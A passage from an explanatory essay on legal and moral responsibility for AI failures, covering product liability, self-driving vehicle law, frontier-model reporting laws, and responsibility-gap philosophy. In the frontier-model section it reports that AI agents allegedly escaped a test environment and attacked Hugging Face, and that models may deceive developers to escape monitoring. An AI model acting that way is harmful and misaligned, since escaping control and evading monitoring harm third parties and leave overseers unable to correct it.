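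The directive makes manufacturers pay for certain injuries if they don't supply updates. It doesn't oblige them to supply updates, but the prospect of paying may be enough to persuade them. They may not have to pay if they supplied an update and the owner didn't install it, because installation may have been outside their control.

Under the *development-risk defence*, manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the European Court of Justice interpreted the older version of this defence as referring to the most advanced accessible knowledge, not to what a particular manufacturer or its industry knew. A company therefore can't rely on the defence merely because its own training data contained no example of an event.

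The defence would be hard to use in the case of the badly towed pickup. Mechanics know how a truck moves when someone drags it with its wheels turned, and engineers could have tested the case in a simulator. A manufacturer might reply that millions of other combinations were equally possible and that nobody could test them all. This argument is stronger when the failure depends on an obscure interaction inside the network, such as a reliance on invisible traces of image compression. But the defence requires that the defect could not have been discovered, so showing that finding it would have been expensive or unlikely is not enough. No court has yet applied the new wording to a learned model.

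The new directive also extends the period for which a manufacturer must show that the defect was undiscoverable. If the manufacturer can still update the product, that period lasts as long as the product is under its control. An accident that publicly reveals the defect can therefore weaken the defence in later cases. Member states may restrict or remove the defence under certain conditions. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it entirely under the old directive.

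In the United States, product liability is mostly a matter for state courts. Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms* argues that companies should be liable even when their AI products evolve in ways they could not foresee, because companies that advertise and price a product's ability to learn as a benefit should also bear the risk that it learns something harmful. This is a recommendation to courts, and some American claims still depend on foreseeability. A negligence claim, for example, usually requires showing that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable danger.

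### Britain's authorised self-driving entity

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised vehicle to have an *authorised self-driving entity*, usually its manufacturer or software developer, before the vehicle drives itself. This entity is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the Act's self-driving test, which requires it to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must set a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

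This duty lasts as long as the authorisation does. If road conditions change and the car can no longer handle them, the entity has to restore its performance, even if the car itself has not deteriorated. If the entity does not, regulators can require it to take specific steps, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act also allows them to order redress for people who have suffered loss.

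If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for taking over, a separate licensed operator oversees the journey and must detect and respond to problems such as breakdowns. One company could hold both roles, as Waymo does in America. Owners have some responsibility too. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer may limit or refuse payment to an insured person who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety.

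The main parts of this system are not yet operating. In June 2025, the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no company has yet had to carry out the duties of an authorised self-driving entity.

### Frontier models in California and New York

Developers of the most capable AI models, known as *frontier models*, must report some failures but have no general statutory duty to repair them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

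The law defines such incidents narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, so one that only damages other people's computers might not qualify. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework that includes how they respond to critical incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation.

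New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. Like the California law, it gives the authorities information they could use to demand changes. But neither law has an equivalent of the American vehicle recall, in which the company must submit a plan to remedy the defect.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and the other against public nuisances. The state is seeking penalties and *abatement*, a court order to remove a continuing danger. If the state wins, a judge could in effect order OpenAI to repair its testing practices.

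The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an inadequate environment without proper oversight, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that the company missed earlier warning signs and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. According to the complaint, OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. None of these allegations has been tested at trial.

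Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. How convincing this claim is depends partly on how one describes the event. Few people could have predicted the agents' exact sequence of actions, but it is much easier to foresee that capable agents might escape a weakly protected test environment and cause damage. The same difficulty arises with training data, where an event can be new under a detailed description but familiar under a broad one.

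California's courts have generally preferred the broader description in negligence cases. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left the road and hit a man in a telephone booth. The state's supreme court held that the general character of the harm must be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. The suit against OpenAI does not rest on negligence, so the ruling doesn't settle it, but a judge may reason similarly. If the 80 incidents occurred before the attack and resembled it, they would be strong evidence that the company could have expected an attack of this kind. The complaint's opening pages do not give their dates.

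### Where the duty falls

The table compares who has to correct a system, leaving aside who pays compensation.

| System | Who must repair it | What triggers the duty | Time limits | If the repair fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American vehicle | Manufacturer | A defect that affects safety | 5 working days to report, a reasonable time to repair | Replacement, refund or an order from NHTSA |
| American medical device | Maker, if the FDA orders it | A serious risk to health | 10 working days to report a correction | Further FDA orders, including recall |
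| High-risk AI in the EU, from December 2027 | Provider | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | Immediate correction, usually 15 days to report a serious incident | Withdrawal from the market and fines |
| British self-driving vehicle, once the Act is in force | Authorised self-driving entity | The vehicle may no longer pass the self-driving test | Set by regulators | Fines, suspension or withdrawal |
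| Frontier model in California or New York | Nobody, under the reporting laws | A critical incident triggers a report only | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | The state may sue under other laws |

Manufacturers usually have the legal duty to repair a system because they control its software. A hospital or employer that bought a model can rarely change its weights, and any change it made would help only its own users. Deployers mainly have to use the system properly, watch for problems, report them and stop using the system if necessary. This division of duties works only if manufacturers learn about the problems. Many American hospitals that use predictive models have not checked the models' accuracy on their own patients, so they may not know of any faults to report.

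When one company both makes and runs a system, as Waymo does, it has no separate customer to complain or demand a refund. Outsiders such as school districts, police officers and the DMV then do much of the checking on whether a repair has failed.

Sometimes nobody has a legal duty to repair a system. None of the laws in the table would generally oblige a forecasting office to correct a weather model that underestimates the strongest cyclones. The new Product Liability Directive excludes free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity, although a company that builds such software into a product can still be liable for it. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can release a corrected version but can't install it on the copies other people run, and those people may have no legal duty to replace their copies.

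## Who is to blame when nobody foresaw the failure, and who ought to revise the model?

Where the law requires nobody to repair a system, someone may still have a moral duty to do it, even if they are not to blame. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gives the example of a child who angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at a family dinner. The parents didn't do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood something about being parents.

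As Goetze summarises the usual philosophical account, people are to blame for a harm only if they caused it, had some control over whether it happened, and knew or should have known that their actions could cause it. The maker of an AI system might not meet these conditions but still owe the victims an explanation and a repair.

### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines cause harms for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. The maker of an ordinary machine describes its behaviour in a manual, which gives the operator control over it. People who burn their house down with a candle are responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. A learning machine has no fixed list of behaviours that a manual could describe.

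1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge and control.
2. Engineers do not write a learning machine's rules line by line. They can't read the rules in its weights, and can't fully test them if it keeps learning in use.
3. Operators often can't supervise the machine either, because it works too fast, has better information than they do or does a job for which no expert is available.
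4. For some of the harm it does, therefore, nobody had enough control to be fairly responsible.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concluded that morality and law must find a way to deal with the responsibility gap without punishing people for what they could not control. One of his examples is a lift that learns from the traffic in its building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since the sale.

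Most makers today cannot give that reply, because they freeze the weights before release and can test the exact version they sell. The second premise is therefore weaker for their systems than for Matthias's lift, but it is still partly true because nobody can test every input. Matthias also conceded that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, and that insurance and taxes can spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The gap he describes concerns blame for a particular act and does not rule out other duties.

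### The choice to use the machine

One reply is that there is no responsibility gap, because somebody chose to use the machine. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's version of this argument. If hospital managers divide a budget between treatments themselves and the result is bad, they are responsible. Di Nucci sees no reason why they should be less responsible if they let a machine decide.

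Danaher answers that people can be blameless in delegating a decision even when the result is blameworthy. People who sensibly take a dispute to an arbitrator are not responsible for the ruling. But an arbitrator is a person who can explain and defend the ruling, and a machine can't take over responsibility in that way. Di Nucci's argument shows that the managers must answer for choosing the machine, including how well they tested it, but it is less convincing as a reason to blame them for every later failure, however careful they were.

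Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some failures are nobody's fault but deny that this is new or troubling. Bridges occasionally collapse even when everyone has taken reasonable precautions. In their view, society can accept the same from AI if the technology reduces the total risk, minimises the risk to each person and fails as rarely as technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this assumes we already know what reasonable care means for a learned system. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but people still disagree about the standard for learned systems.

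Daniel Tigard goes further and argues that there can be no responsibility gap. He reasons that if we can trace a harm to a person, that person is responsible, and if we can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so nothing is missing. This reasoning is sound about blame, but an injured person may still lack compensation, an explanation or any assurance that the failure won't happen again. Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that such disagreements continue an older dispute about the importance of *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who values blame mainly because it keeps makers careful will still see a gap when a harm can't be traced to anyone.

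### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people use the word "responsibility" for at least four things, and that AI can weaken each of them. The table pairs each resulting gap with a measure that would partly fill it.

| Gap | What is missing | Example | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame fairly | A crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented | Clear standards of care |
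| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis | Models that users can understand |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain decisions to the public | A contractor that won't disclose why its software made mistakes over welfare benefits | Disclosure rules for contractors |
| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm, and are able and willing to | A manager who believes that a product's side effects are not her concern | Training and clearly assigned duties |

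They warn that no single remedy is enough. A new liability rule may compensate victims without making engineers more careful, and software that explains itself is of little use in an organisation where nobody asks questions. They also note that large bureaucracies had culpability gaps long before AI, because so many people each contributed a little to a decision. Such gaps matter partly because people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to prevent harm.

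The fourth gap is the most useful addition because it concerns what people do before anything goes wrong, but it may not be a gap in Matthias's sense. A manager who ignores an obvious duty is at fault, and calling this a "gap" risks making an ordinary failing sound like a property of the technology. The label fits better when people don't know they have the duty because nobody in their profession taught them.

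Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose a broader solution, *meaningful human control*, which means designing the machine and the organisation around it to respond to relevant human reasons and abilities. They only outline it, and it would require more than giving a person the final say. The remote agent in Austin had the final say on whether a Waymo car should pass a school bus, and gave the wrong answer.

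### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Goetze argues that developers must take responsibility even if nobody is to blame. Parents shape how their children behave, and it is often unclear where the parents' influence ends and the child's own will begins. Goetze calls this relationship *moral entanglement*. Developers have a similar relationship with a model, because they choose its training data, what to reward and when to stop training. When the model causes harm, they should do much of what a guilty person would have to do: apologise, explain what happened, compensate the victims where possible, and change both the system and the way they build such systems.

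This account explains how someone can have a duty to repair without being to blame, but it doesn't explain as well how strong that duty is. Goetze holds that its strength depends on how important the connection is to a person's identity, which is why parents owe more for what their children do than citizens owe for what their state does. An engineer who regards programming as just a job would then seem to owe less than a devoted colleague who did the same work, though the victim needs the same help from either.

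It also puts much of the burden on individuals. Goetze's workplace example is an employee who apologises for environmental damage the employer caused, but an employee usually can't release a software update or pay compensation. The company can do both, and it chose to sell the product and profits from it, so the duty falls more naturally on the company. Matthias seems to have moved in this direction too. According to The Irish Times (2023), he now thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

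### A gap worth having

Danaher defends some responsibility gaps in the case of *tragic choices*, where every option breaks a real obligation. A doctor with two dying patients, one aged 80 and the other 50, may have time to save only one. The doctor may feel guilty about either choice, and other people may assign blame unfairly. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but this helps only if people also stop looking for someone to blame.

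Companies could use machines to hide choices that were not tragic. Danaher discusses a case in which Facebook's advertising system enabled antisemitic advertisements. The company pointed to the complexity of its algorithm, although it controlled the algorithm and earned money from the advertisements. Danaher replies that people should have to show openly that a choice is truly tragic before they delegate it. He adds that social insurance funds could pay for unexpected harm.

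Even with these safeguards, the argument covers few of the failures that unfamiliar events cause. A robotaxi that drives into a flood faces no moral dilemma, because it could stop. Danaher also says people should delegate only when they are confident the system is reliable, and they seldom have good grounds for that confidence when its inputs are unlike its training data.

### What a maker can foresee

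Matthias argued that predicting failures statistically is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question", because knowing that 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance does not guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong. He was right that nobody can tell from such a figure which passenger will be stranded, but the maker can tell that some will be and prepare for that.

In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another, and he called them *normal accidents*. Shrivastava and colleagues replied that this inevitability doesn't matter in practice if the accident is likely to come long after the system has been retired (reported in Williams and Yampolskiy, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, 2021).

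Whether that reply works depends on scale. Suppose one robotaxi ride in a million (an invented rate) ends in a serious failure of a kind nobody has thought of. Someone who takes 1,000 rides a year would expect one such failure in 1,000 years. A company that gives 400,000 rides a week, as Waymo does, would expect about 21 a year. If the failures are independent, its chance of a year without any is e^(−20.8), or about one in a billion. The company can therefore be practically certain that some will happen, even though it can't foresee any particular one.

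A maker that can't foresee specific events can still reasonably be expected to prepare for surprises, though not to prevent each one. It can add a guard that limits the damage, monitor for failures, keep enough staff to respond and set money aside for victims. It should also warn the people it puts at risk. If it keeps a good record of past surprises, it can use the Good-Turing method to estimate how often new kinds will occur.

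Williams and Yampolskiy describe organisations that run dangerous systems for long periods without major accidents. These organisations train constantly (often in simulators), keep backups and let front-line staff make decisions. But a good safety record can make people complacent, and daily practice may drift from the written procedures. A maker therefore has to keep up its preparations even after years without a major accident.

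How much of the responsibility gap remains depends on when ignorance is an excuse. Goetze contrasts two views. Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorant people are to blame only if their ignorance results from something they knew was wrong when they did it. George Sher holds that they can be to blame even without such an act, if the ignorance comes from their own attitudes and habits. Suppose an engineer never thought of testing a pickup towed at an angle. Zimmerman would probably excuse the engineer, while Sher might not if the oversight came from carelessness. On both views, a manager is to blame for releasing the system without any monitoring while knowing that surprises are certain and that ignoring them is wrong.

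### The moral crumple zone

People often blame someone even when blame is hard to justify. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term in its title for a human operator who is blamed for a failure over which they had only limited control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

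Elish's examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the steam generators, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a pipe that kept clogging. The operators did make mistakes, partly because other people had given them misleading instruments.

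The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The operators had seen no sign of the overdoses, and by the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish suggests that a moral crumple zone is more likely to form just after a highly publicised accident, when the operator is visible and the causes are still unclear.

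The 2018 crash in Tempe, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, was this kind of accident. Elish notes that within days, the city's police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and the safety operator could face charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. She also thought the video of the collision probably misrepresented what happened, and recommended an expert analysis of what the operator could have seen.

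Prosecutors later charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyers said that the television show was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat while she was looking at a work phone with a messaging program for Uber's employees. One of them argued that a crash was inevitable without a second employee in the car.

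The argument about the fleet also applies to people. Uber couldn't know which operator would look away at the wrong moment, but it had already caught some breaking its phone policy and could be nearly certain that others would. Uber's self-driving unit also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was the main cause of the crash, and that Uber's poor safety procedures, its weak supervision of operators and the state's insufficient oversight of testing contributed.

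Elish wrote before Vasquez was charged, and her concept only partly fits the outcome. An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash, and watching the road was Vasquez's job, so some of the blame was fair. But only she was convicted of a crime, although Uber had made her mistake more likely and more dangerous. There may have been sound legal reasons for not charging Uber, but outsiders cannot judge them from Polk's letter.

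Uber did much of its duty to put things right after the crash, though no court found it guilty of a crime. Meyer (2019) reports that the company settled with Herzberg's family and closed its testing programme in Arizona. Uber also rewrote its software, and told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Who should change what

After a failure, the people who run a system may need to revise their expectations as well as the model. In Tempe, better software alone would not have stopped Uber's engineers from relying too much on the operator. In Matthias's terms, a surprising failure shows that the manual was wrong, and people who keep working from it are likely to be surprised again. A second failure of the same kind is much harder to excuse as unforeseen.

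But a maker can easily tell operators to expect more failures, and this can turn them into a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little control over. Operators can't revise their expectations of software they don't know about. MITRE's *We're Not Done Yet* describes how Boeing initially blamed foreign pilots for the 737 MAX crashes, although the pilots' manual had not mentioned the software involved.

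The case for placing the main duty on makers, as the law usually does, is stronger because normally only they can change the weights. They also know the most about how they trained the model, though they depend on users to report problems.

A third argument is that people can overreact to rare failures. According to NTSB testimony to the US Senate, 36,560 people were killed on American roads in 2018, and the large majority of crashes were linked to human error. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers cause ten deaths per billion miles and robotaxis cause two. If a robotaxi failure led to human drivers replacing robotaxis for a billion miles, there would be eight more deaths, even if the original failure was horrifying.

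The same arithmetic can support a narrower restriction. Suppose freeways account for 0.7 of the robotaxis' two deaths per billion miles, and human drivers would have caused only 0.5 there. Keeping the robotaxis off freeways would save 0.2 lives per billion miles and keep the benefit on other roads. An average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that only counting lives neglects individual rights and fairness. A road worker may reasonably ask for protection from a car that makes other people safer.

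All three arguments apply to a hospital that uses a sepsis model it can't alter. If a new infection makes the alerts less reliable, the hospital can still revise its staff's expectations by telling them which patients the model gets wrong and that the absence of an alert no longer means much. To learn this, it needs to test the model on its own patients, using records the supplier hasn't trained on. MITRE reports that some government agencies have given suppliers all their data and forgotten to keep any for testing.

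The hospital also has to report the problem to the maker and press for a correction. This will be easier if its contract gives it access to the maker's test results and sets a deadline for repairs. Because the hospital can't change the weights, it isn't responsible for retraining the model, but it still has to decide whether to keep using it. Like Di Nucci's managers, the people who chose the model are responsible for that choice, and they are also responsible for continuing to use it while they leave the alerts on.

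To avoid overreacting, the hospital should ask whether patients would do better without the model, rather than whether the model is worse than it used to be. Suppose it used to find ten cases a month that staff would have missed, and now finds four. If its false alarms distract staff so much that they miss one other case a month, the hospital still finds three more cases with the model than without it. If staff miss six, the hospital would find two more by switching the model off. Until the managers have worked this out, they should be slow to blame a nurse who overlooks one true alert among dozens of false ones.
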